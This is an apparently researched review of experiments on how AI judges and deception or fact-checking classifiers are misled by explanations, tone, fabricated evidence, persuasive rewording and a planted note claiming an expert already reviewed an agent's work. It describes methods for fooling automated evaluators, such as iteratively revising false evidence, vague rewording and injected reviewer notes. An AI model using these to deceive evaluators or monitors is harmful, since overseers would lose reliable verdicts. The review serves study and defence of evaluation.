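With explanations, the judges accepted more wrong answers but also more right ones, so their accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Gemma 3-27B's accuracy even rose, although it caught fewer errors. Accuracy would fall much further in a collection of mostly false claims. If nine in ten answers were wrong, the same average acceptance rates would give an accuracy of 46% without an explanation and 35% with a plain justification.

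Judges also reversed firm verdicts. After reading a supporting explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect". Some of these reversals are noise, since judges also accepted 10% of such answers after reading an empty explanation.

To test whether judges resist wrong answers when they know the right ones, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini invent wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges got 93.2% of these questions right when they answered for themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one. Knowing the answer therefore helped a good deal, but the judges did not always use what they knew, as also happens with people in the illusory truth effect.

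### Two judges that resisted

Seeing an explanation lowered the open models' rejection rate for wrong answers by about 20 points on average. It lowered the rate by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models and raised it for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 63.5% to 67.7% when they came with a supporting one. Its criterion moved toward rejection by about 0.12, and by almost the same amount when the explanation was empty. The model seems to have become slightly stricter whenever there was extra text, regardless of its content.

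GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%. Its d′ rose by between 0.22 and 0.50, but it also rose by 0.29 when the explanations were empty, so the increase doesn't show that Luna learned anything from their content. On a second set of images, with explanations by a different model, Luna did become more willing to accept wrong answers, so Gemini 3.1 Pro is the better example of resistance.

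It is hard to say how today's leading models would do, because none was among the 14 tested and the researchers ran the commercial judges at the lowest reasoning setting available. Even when they asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers. The effect was largest when the answer and the explanation formed a single reply. Ratings of wrong answers then rose by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main test. This is discouraging because persuasive prose usually mixes claims and support in this way.

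### When a judge reads the reasoning behind an answer

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, ran a similar comparison with text alone. One model wrote out its reasoning and then answered a question. A judge received either only the answer or the answer with the reasoning, and had to label the answer "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. The researchers counted "certain" as acceptance.

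The small open model Qwen3-8B correctly answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. When Qwen3-8B also judged the answers, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted rose from 38.2% without the reasoning to 65.8% with it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, that share fell from 22.0% to 5.8%. The table gives acceptance rates separately for wrong and right answers, with d′ and c calculated from the published figures. Each cell shows the value without the reasoning, then with it.

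| Writer | Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.0 → 0.7 | −0.5 → −1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.9 → 1.6 | −0.4 → +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% | 2.5 → 0.7 | −0.3 → −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% | 2.6 → 0.4 | −0.1 → −0.5 |

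Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning to find errors. Claude's accuracy on Qwen's answers rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it also stopped accepting many right answers, and its d′ did not increase. Its accuracy improved because it became stricter and more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same acceptance rates would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%. Claude may well have found real errors in some of the reasoning, but on these figures it mainly became stricter.

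The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 are more worrying because its reasoning misled all six judges that Tu and colleagues tested on these answers, including the strong ones, and d′ collapsed. In Cai and colleagues' experiment only the criterion moved, possibly because the judges had little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in the first place. GPT-4o and Claude could separate DeepSeek's right answers from its wrong ones very well until they were shown the reasoning, which then seems to have overridden their own knowledge.

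How much reasoning misleads a judge may depend on which model wrote it. With GPT-4o as the judge, reasoning from Qwen3-8B lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 2 points. Reasoning from the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B raised it by 7 and 6 points, and DeepSeek's raised it by 70. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. Qwen3-8B's reasoning can be visibly shaky. In one example, it names the woman in a Green Day video after guessing that she may have been a fan, then that she was a friend's girlfriend. A judge that does well on clumsy reasoning could therefore still do badly on more polished reasoning, even without deliberately deceptive evidence.

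These judges are older models, and they had to answer without any reasoning of their own. A model that worked out the answer first might still give the verdict that its knowledge supports.

### What the judges reward

It would be natural to conclude from all this that models reward fluent writing. Cai and colleagues' empty and mismatched explanations suggest otherwise.

Empty explanations moved the judges slightly toward rejection. By one measure, the empty explanations were the most fluent texts in the experiment, because they were the most predictable to GPT-2, a small language model (a perplexity of 32, against 45 to 60 for the supporting explanations). But human raters gave them 3.2 out of 5 for readability, compared with about 4.7 for the supporting explanations. The printed example also ends with a claim of only "moderate confidence", which may have contributed to the shift toward rejection.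 The empty explanations alone are therefore weak evidence that fluency doesn't matter.

Mismatched explanations, which are about something other than the answer, are a better test. Their perplexity of 53 is within the range for supporting explanations, and people rated them 4.1 for readability, though they rated only about a dozen. They had by far the largest effect of any type of explanation, making judges more likely to reject an answer. With these explanations, judges rejected more than half of the right answers. These rejections were mistakes, but they show that the judges' verdicts depended partly on whether the explanation fitted the answer.

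The amount of rhetoric made no measurable difference either. Three models rated how much each explanation relied on rhetoric such as flattery, urgency or appeals to authority, and they largely agreed about which techniques used the most. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with the fall in rejection. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, and packing in information, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. The average ratings only ranged from about 1.8 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, so more overblown writing might have a different effect. All the rewrites kept the evidence from the original reasoning, which is probably why they worked about equally well.

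Tu and colleagues tried to disrupt fluency directly. They inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as the statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. When these came at the start, GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of answers instead of 48.6%, and Qwen3-8B accepted 61.0% instead of 91.0%. When they came at the end, acceptance fell less, to 39.2% and 86.0%. False insertions usually lowered acceptance further, but more false sentences did not consistently lower it more.

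The inserted sentences are grammatical and well written, so they disrupt the coherence of the reasoning without making it less polished. The test also doesn't show that the judges became better at catching errors. In this set, 44.8% of the answers were right, so a judge that accepts only 18.4% of all answers must reject at least 59% of the right ones.

These experiments suggest that judges favor answers that come with coherent support for that particular answer, even if the support isn't strong. Cai and colleagues used another model to estimate how strongly each explanation implied its answer. Plain justifications averaged 0.70 and reasoning traces 0.49, yet the traces were slightly more effective. The made-up claim about the Corinth Canal has this kind of support, because a difference in water level would be a reason to build locks.

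### Arguments for and against

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether supporting arguments raise plausibility ratings and opposing arguments lower them. It used everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of 200 answers. People and 17 models then rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The arguments contained no new evidence and only pointed out circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely, for instance that people often share a bedroom.

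These are the average ratings from eight OpenAI models on questions about social situations:

| What the judge read | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 3.98 | 2.26 | 1.72 |
| An argument for it | 4.25 | 3.14 | 1.11 |
| An argument against it | 2.28 | 1.52 | 0.76 |
| Both arguments | 3.38 | 2.42 | 0.96 |

An argument in favor raised the ratings of wrong answers much more than those of correct ones. An argument against lowered both, but it lowered the ratings of correct answers more. Every kind of argument therefore narrowed the gap between correct and wrong answers, and showing both sides did not restore it. This is partly due to the limits of the scale, since an answer already rated near 4 has little room to rise. Unlike d′, the gap also ignores how widely the ratings vary. Still, these figures are no evidence that seeing both sides makes a model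 better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Arguments against an answer had more influence than arguments for it, while an argument's length hardly mattered. The nine models from other companies showed the same pattern, although opposing arguments affected them less. OpenAI's models may have been more responsive because one of them wrote the arguments.

Unlike the models, people rated correct answers lower after reading an argument for them. Their ratings of correct answers fell by 0.26 on the social questions, while their ratings of wrong ones rose by 0.47. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers take this to mean it is only plausible. The models' ratings did not seem to reflect that interpretation.

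"Correct" here means the answer the dataset's creators marked as best. The study is therefore about what normally happens, and an unusual answer could be true in a real case. Specialized claims might leave less room for argument, or more if the judge knows little about the subject.

### Hedged and assured wording

An author can also change how certain a claim sounds without giving any reasons. An early benchmark, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to answers that people had already checked for correctness. The judge also received the correct answer, so it could assess the answers without relying on tone.

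Here is how GPT-4o judged 1,000 answers that GPT-4 had written. The d′ and c values follow from the published accuracies.

| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 92.7% | 17.9% | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| Assured | 91.2% | 16.7% | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Hedged | 73.7% | 11.4% | 1.8 | +0.3 |

GPT-4o accepted considerably fewer answers when they were hedged, and it was somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Assured wording had no advantage over neutral wording. Most of the model judges favored neutral wording, then assured, then hedged. GPT-4-turbo, however, accepted slightly more right answers when they were hedged. Human judges were about 87% accurate whatever the wording.

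Some of the hedges may have changed the meaning of the answers as well as their tone. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict judge might reasonably treat as declining to answer. That would not justify the size of the penalty in another test, where Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to those answers.

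When judges chose between a right and a wrong answer, a confident tone again failed to help the wrong one, but hedging the right one did. GPT-4o picked the right answer 93.3% of the time when both were neutral. When the right answer was hedged, this fell to 88.3% against a neutral wrong answer and 90.3% against a confident one. The weaker Llama-3-8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8% and 52.2%, respectively. Someone promoting a falsehood to these judges would have done slightly better to state it plainly than confidently.

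Newer tests find that a judge model can favor more assertive answers, and that the strength of this preference depends at least partly on the prompt. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive. With an ordinary prompt, this shifted the outcome by 4 to 11 percentage points. A second prompt increased the shift to between 8 and 14 points, and a third reduced it to 2 points or less.

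Tone probably matters most when the judge knows nothing else. In a small test in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), an AI agent handled access requests using a stored note about a user named Alice, who was only allowed to view files. The agent granted 67% of the unauthorized requests when the note stated flatly that she was an administrator, but almost none when the same false claim was hedged. The agent had no other information about Alice, so trusting a hedged note less was sensible. But two popular memory systems, which condense conversations into notes, turned every version of the false claim into a confident one, so a judge relying on those notes would not see the original doubt.

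Stating a claim with great certainty can also lead a model to check it. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models statements of the form "I am 80% confident that X" and asked whether the speaker was indeed 80% confident. The correct answer is always yes, whether or not X is true. Five of the larger models mostly answered correctly at confidence levels from 0% to 80%. At 100%, their accuracy dropped by 18% to 48% on false claims but changed by less than 5% on true claims. The models often answered whether X was true instead of what the speaker believed. This result makes it less likely that models simply defer to whoever sounds surest, although the experiment didn't test truth judgments.

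People seem to examine confident explanations less closely. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral question and asked whether it contained an error. Participants reported one in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their trust in the model barely changed. Park and colleagues call this a fall in error detection, but the figures seem to include explanations without errors, because their average is lower than the rate for flawed explanations alone, about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less ready to report a problem, whether or not there was one.

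### Telling the judge to be careful

The simplest remedy is to warn the judge. Cai and colleagues tested this on answers with persuasive explanations by adding a sentence to the prompt for ten of their judges. Some versions warned that the explanation might bias the judge or might be persuasive, and another asked the judge to summarize the explanation first. These worked less well than asking the judge to be conservative about accepting answers, which raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25%, or asking it to work out its own answer first, which raised rejection by 13%.

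These are relative gains. If the ten judges had been rejecting about 30% of wrong answers, like the full group, the gains come to about 7 and 4 points, smaller than the drop the explanations caused. The results also varied a lot between models. The conservative instruction raised rejection by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

Asking a judge to be conservative is only asking it to move its criterion. Having it solve the question first should do more, because the judge then uses its own knowledge before the explanation can interfere. But this was a weak test of that idea, because the prompt still required judges to output only a letter, so they had nowhere to write their own answer, and they had already seen the explanation.

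Telling a judge what to look for may be more useful than telling it to be careful. Park and colleagues also tested whether models could find errors in reasoning, and the models had most trouble with missing steps, where there is no incorrect statement to flag. A model given a general request to look for errors detected 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. When the prompt described the possible types of error, the model detected 79% of omissions with the same false alarm rate, which implies that d′ for detecting omissions rose from about 0.3 to 1.6. A prompt that focused only on omissions caught 90% of them but flagged half of the sound explanations, for a d′ of about 1.3.

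## How judges fare against false text written to convince

Someone who wants a false text to pass can find out what the judge responds to and supply it. Suppose 60% of honest accounts and 40% of invented ones are detailed. Finding detail multiplies the odds that an account is honest by 60/40, or 1.5. Once liars add detail as often as honest people do, the factor is 60/60, or 1, and detail no longer helps the judge tell them apart. If 80% of invented accounts are detailed, the factor falls to 0.75, and a judge who still trusts detail will do worse than one who ignores it.

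Adding detail takes a writer almost no effort, especially with a language model's help, but inventing details that someone could check is riskier. If a writer claims to have passed through the Corinth Canal's two locks on a named ferry last Tuesday, readers can check a map and a ferry timetable, and they can learn that the canal has no locks. But the writer runs this risk only if the judge already knows the facts or looks them up.

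### Rewriting aimed at one judge

*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) tested how much a liar gains by knowing who or what will judge the story. The study used 505 autobiographical stories, about half of them true. For the rest, people read a short summary of someone else's experience and wrote about it as their own. GPT-4o rewrote only the invented stories, to suit either human readers, who would rate how detailed each story was, or a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases.

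The table shows AUROCs. Those for the original stories come from an earlier experiment in the same paper.

| Judge | Original stories | Lies rewritten for people | Lies rewritten for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rating detail | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Word-counting classifier | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

When text was rewritten to fool either the classifier or the human judges, the targeted judge fell to chance and the other did about as well as before. The classifier's result is clearer because people were barely better than chance to begin with. A liar who doesn't know which judge will read the text is therefore at a disadvantage, so keeping the judge's method secret might help. Secrecy offers little protection if the liar can submit drafts and see the verdicts.

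In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a more capable classifier on the same collection, with an accuracy of 78% and an AUROC of 0.86. People and the open model Llama 3.3 then tried to reverse its verdicts by rewriting statements so that lies looked true and truths looked like lies, without changing the meaning. They had up to ten attempts at each statement and received the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one. The analysis covers 501 of these rewriting sequences, 223 by people and 278 by the model.

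| Writer | Lies that became "truthful" | Truths that became "deceptive" | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% | 0.77 |

Lies rewritten by the model got past the classifier far more often than lies rewritten by people, but the model's rewriting lowered the AUROC less. After the model's rewriting, the classifier accepted 96% of truths and 91% of lies. Almost everything scored above the threshold, but truths still tended to score higher than lies, so sensitivity (d′) was about 0.4 and bias (c) was about −1.5, which is a strong bias toward accepting. After people's rewriting, the classifier accepted 48% of truths and 53% of lies. It could no longer tell them apart (d′ of about −0.1), but it had almost no bias toward accepting or rejecting (c of about 0).

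Measurements of the wording help explain the asymmetry. When people disguised a lie, they raised the ratio of sensory and contextual detail to words about thinking, and when they disguised a truth they lowered it, as reality monitoring theory would suggest. Llama raised the ratio and made sentences more complex in both cases. It seems to have rewritten lies and truths in the same way, and the results happened to resemble what the classifier judged truthful.

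Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest and helpful may have left them without a good sense of what insincere writing looks like, though this is speculative. They also point out that disguising a lie may be easier than making a truth look false, because a rewrite can remove many suspicious features at once, while making a truth look false requires adding the right ones. This can't fully explain the result, since people managed both equally well. The study tested only one classifier, and Llama 3.3 is an old model, although it did better in preliminary tests than the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.

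### When honest authors polish their text too

Some of Llama's success at fooling the classifier did not come from trying to deceive it. Pfründer and colleagues also asked Llama to paraphrase the same statements once, without mentioning lies or classifiers. The classifier then judged 35.4% of the lies truthful, compared with 53.8% after Llama's first deliberate attempt to deceive. It judged only 0.8% of the paraphrased truths deceptive. The researchers had chosen statements that the classifier originally judged correctly with at least 80% confidence, so its accuracy could only fall, and part of the effect is probably regression to the mean. Even so, a liar could fool this classifier fairly often just by asking a model to paraphrase the lie.

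The classifier rarely flagged true stories that had been polished with AI, but its "truthful" verdict would be weak evidence of honesty if everyone polished their stories this way. If the original classifier errs equally often on truths and lies, that verdict multiplies the odds of honesty by 78/22, or about 3.5. The factor falls to about 1.1 when 99.2% of polished truths and 90.6% of carefully disguised lies pass.

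Honest people who write without AI could be worse off. Under the same assumption, the classifier flags about 22% of their statements as deceptive, but only about 9% of the disguised lies. Raising the threshold would catch more of the lies, but it would also flag more of these honest writers. The percentages are rough because they come from different sets of statements, but any judge that treats polish as a sign of honesty has the same general problem.

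### False evidence that a judge can't refute

A judge can check more facts in a news claim than in an autobiographical story, which offers almost none, so stored knowledge should give it some protection against persuasive falsehoods. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Facade of Truth* with MisBelief, a set of 4,800 false claims based on real news articles in eight subject areas. Some claims openly contradict the facts, some mix true and false details, and the hardest distort an article only slightly.

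GPT-4.1 wrote the claims and then invented evidence for them, such as expert statements. In up to several rounds, one copy of the model looked for conflicts with well-known facts and another revised the evidence to remove them. Seven judges (six models, one of them both with and without reasoning) rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. These are average ratings for the hardest claims:

| Judge | Claim alone | With first-draft evidence | After three revisions |
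|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

All the judges doubted the claims when they were presented without evidence. First-draft evidence changed their belief little and made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical, but revised evidence raised every judge's belief past the middle of the scale. Across all judges and difficulty levels, belief rose by an average of 93.0%, or about 1.6 points. The percentage is an awkward measure here because the scale starts at 1, and the same rise in points is a larger percentage when the starting score is lower.

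The difference between drafts and revisions fits the idea that checkable facts are hard to fake. A judge can spot a draft that conflicts with something it knows. The revisions removed those conflicts, leaving evidence that a closed-book judge could not refute. A knowledgeable judge can therefore catch careless liars, but careful ones can keep to what it doesn't know. Reasoning didn't help here either. With revised evidence, Qwen-turbo's belief in the false claims was 23.1% higher when it reasoned than when it didn't, perhaps because it elaborated on premises it should have questioned.

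The judges were not obviously foolish. It is reasonable for a person to believe an unfamiliar news story somewhat more after reading that several experts have confirmed it, if they have no way to check. The reported ratings cover only false claims, and genuine evidence might raise belief in true claims as much or more, in which case d′ could increase. The results therefore show that invented evidence makes judges more willing to accept falsehoods, but not whether it makes them worse at telling falsehoods from truths.

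Wan and colleagues propose having a second model describe the intention behind the evidence before the judge reads it. When GPT-4.1 wrote these warnings, belief in the false claims fell by 31.8% on average. GPT-5's rating of the hardest claims dropped from 3.91 to 2.81, which is still well above its rating of the same claims without the evidence. This remedy, too, has yet to be tested on true claims. A warning that evidence may be deceptive would probably lower belief in those as well, so no one can yet say that the remedy improves judgment.

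*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares true and false passages and finds that their content matters much more than their style. A relevant false passage lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points in every model and task, while a relevant true one raised it. Filler, irrelevant truths and irrelevant falsehoods changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception. No rhetorical style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third compared with a plainly stated false fact. False text therefore seems to persuade through what it asserts, which agrees with Cai and colleagues' finding that the amount of rhetoric in an explanation made no difference.

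### Rewording a claim and hiding its evidence

Wording can matter more when it changes how precise a claim is. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a small language model reword claims from FEVER and FEVEROUS, two collections of claims that researchers had checked against Wikipedia. The rewordings used 15 persuasion techniques, including slogans, appeals to popularity and deliberate vagueness.

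A fact-checking system of this kind has a retriever, which finds relevant pages, and a verifier, which compares them with the claim. To test the verifier separately, the researchers gave it either the claim alone or the claim with the correct evidence attached. The verifier in the table is RoBERTa, a small language model trained for this task. The last two columns show the share of its previously correct verdicts that rewording reversed.

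| Claims and information given | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False claims newly accepted | True claims newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, claim alone | 81.4% | 68.2% | 30.6% | 21.7% |
| FEVER, with evidence | 94.3% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 39.2% |
| FEVEROUS, claim alone | 64.1% | 57.5% | 31.8% | 29.9% |
| FEVEROUS, with evidence | 89.4% | 72.6% | 3.9% | 44.9% |

Neutral paraphrasing lowered accuracy with evidence much less, by 3 points on FEVER and about 1 on FEVEROUS. Two larger models lost about as much accuracy to persuasive rewording as RoBERTa did.

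Without evidence, persuasive wording got the verifier to accept almost a third of the false claims, compared with only 4% to 7% when it had evidence. With evidence, though, the verifier also rejected many more true claims, presumably because their wording no longer matched the evidence. Some of these rejections may be fair. The researchers kept rewording techniques for which human annotators gave more than 80% of the reworded claims their original label. Fewer than 1.5% of the claims switched between true and false, so some of the rest had apparently become too vague to verify.

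These figures assume that the writer picks a technique at random. A writer who could test all 15 versions and use the most effective would get far more false claims past the verifier. The verifier missed over 99% of the false claims when it had no evidence. With evidence, it missed 75.9% on FEVER and 43.4% on FEVEROUS, where claims come with more evidence. Such a writer needs repeated access to the verifier, which a public chatbot or fact-checking service might provide.

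Rewording also made the evidence harder to find. Leite and colleagues measured how much of the correct evidence appeared among a retriever's first five results. This share fell by 17 percentage points on FEVER and 16 on FEVEROUS for a retriever that matches keywords, and by 8 and 12 points for one that matches meanings. These losses add to the verifier's, because the tests with evidence assumed that the retriever had already found the right pages.

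Vagueness was the most damaging technique in both retrieval and verification. Averaged over the two collections, it lowered the share of evidence that the keyword retriever found by 54 percentage points, and the share that the other retriever found by 44. On FEVER, it also got 73% of false claims past the verifier when the verifier had no evidence, and 38% when it did. Attacks on someone's reputation and attempts to change the subject almost never worked when the verifier had the evidence. A vague claim asserts less, so there is less for evidence to contradict. This makes vagueness an easy way to get past a judge who checks facts, though it also leaves readers with a less specific falsehood.

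### Looking things up

Persuasive text works best on judges that have nothing to compare it with, so judges should do better if they search for evidence. Recent comparisons mostly support this. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) draws its claims, in five languages, from posts on the social network X that users corrected through Community Notes in 2025. The table gives three models' macro F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for 3,578 of the most recent claims.

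| Model | Closed-book | With reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

Without reasoning or search, GPT-5-nano did no better than a judge that called every claim true, which would score about 39. Reasoning helped two of these models but slightly hurt Gemini, and it hurt two open models in the study. Search helped all three. In a check of the data, the labels matched independent judgments of the facts for only 90.3% of the claims, so a judge that scores 83.8 has less room to improve than it appears.

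Search helped less reliably in a study of American politics. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's six-level verdicts on about 6,000 claims. Without search, standard models had macro F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Gemini models did worse with it. The Gemini models almost never cited a web page, so they may not have used search much.

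Both studies used claims that someone had already corrected. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers, so it often only had to find the verdict and copy it. Models in that study did best, with F1 scores of up to 0.90, when they were given summaries of PolitiFact articles that included the verdicts. This shows that models can use good evidence when they get it, but a new falsehood has no such article yet.

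Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, avoided this problem by asking about facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. Search raised accuracy on claims by 27 to 42 percentage points, but models often relied on the short extracts in the search results without opening a page. When asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna searched once, opened nothing and said yes, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss in March.

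In a controlled version of the search, answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Harder questions might explain part of that gap, but a second test makes it likely that reading the page also helps. The open model Gemma 4 endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page, and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt. It had not opened a page in any of the 14 failures. Other models still made some mistakes with the page in their prompts.

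Unlike those outdated pages, the false article in *The Synthetic Web* (2026) was written to deceive. It was plausible and appeared at the top of the search results in a simulated internet. The accuracy of six frontier models collapsed, even though they had unlimited access to truthful pages. They searched little further and remained badly overconfident. Search still makes deception harder, because getting a false page to the top of real search results is harder than polishing a paragraph. But if a judge stops at the first answer that seems good, the writer has to get only one false page there.

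Search can also help human judges. In *CANDY* (2025), people used GPT-4o to check Chinese claims. They were most accurate when the model could retrieve web pages, scoring 77% to 88% depending on their education and on whether the claims were newer than the model's training data. GPT-4o alone scored 71% on the newer claims and 78% on the older ones.

### One false note to a judge with tools

A judge that inspects the work it is judging should be the hardest to mislead. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as moving a database or fixing software. These judges can run code, query the database and open files. The researchers recorded a judge's verdict, then repeated the test with a note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

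The note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, and it had some effect on all four judges and all five sets of tasks. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely, then failed the agent anyway because of the expert's supposed opinion. In about 70% of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge likewise investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. The two open models more often invented support for the note or stopped investigating too soon.

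The Claude judges changed correct verdicts slightly more often in runs where they took more steps, while the open models did so less often. This correlation doesn't show that the extra steps caused the difference, because difficult cases may both require more steps and leave more room for doubt.

Deferring to an expert is often sensible, and the judges had no reason to think this one was unreliable. The note reversed 30% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong verdicts, compared with 18% of its correct ones, so the evidence Sonnet had gathered still had some influence. But a judge that is mostly right at first can still become less accurate, because it has more correct verdicts to reverse than wrong ones. If Sonnet were right 80% of the time and every note contradicted its first verdict, these rates would lower its accuracy to about 72%.

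A one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews cut the harmful reversals to 5% and the helpful ones to 12%. With the warning, accuracy in the same example would be about 78%. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note to expect, so it might work less well against other kinds of pressure.

The note had the most effect in the judge's instructions or in a final message from the user, and about half as much when it appeared partway through the record of the agent's work. A deceptive author usually controls only the text under review, and so is limited to the weaker placement. But the author doesn't need to sound very sure. Even a remark in which a reviewer admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

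### Arguments on both sides

A judge who reads only the case for a claim could ask someone else for the case against it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on people. Each participant judged whether an AI model's answers to eight difficult science and mathematics problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had finished secondary school but probably could not solve the problems themselves. The five groups, of 25 people each, saw different explanations. The d′ and c values follow from the published acceptance rates.

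| Explanation shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Palod and colleagues' acceptance rates don't fully support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw a summary of the reasoning also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation, and d′ was at least as high with full reasoning as with two-sided explanations. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so all of these differences in d′ could be due to chance.

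Two-sided arguments do seem to have an advantage. They left people about as willing to accept an answer as before, while the full reasoning or an argument only for the answer made people more willing to accept any answer. This matters most when false answers are common. If nine in ten answers were wrong, the same acceptance rates would give 55% accuracy with two-sided arguments, 49% with full reasoning and 45% with only the argument in favor. People didn't notice the danger of one-sided arguments. They rated these the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written them afterwards.

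Language models may not benefit in the same way. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, models rated correct and wrong answers closer together when shown an argument on each side than when shown no argument. Those arguments contained no new evidence, and neither study used an opponent who could look things up. An opposing argument that cites checkable evidence, such as a map showing the Corinth Canal at sea level, would give either kind of judge a better basis for deciding than another merely plausible argument.

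## Asking a model whether it believes its own answer

A judge reading a stranger's text has only the text and its own knowledge, but if a language model wrote the text, someone can ask that model about it. Suppose a model has learned that the Corinth Canal runs at sea level, but a prompt leads it to write that the canal has two locks. The weights that produced the sentence also hold the knowledge that contradicts it, so asking the model about its answer may reveal a doubt that the sentence doesn't show. The revised evidence in Wan and colleagues' study fooled judges by sticking to claims they couldn't refute, which is harder to do when the author and the judge have the same knowledge.

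Asking a model whether it believes its own answer can only help detect lies. If the model has the facts wrong, it has no information that contradicts its answer, so its report will be as mistaken as the answer.

### Belief and commitment

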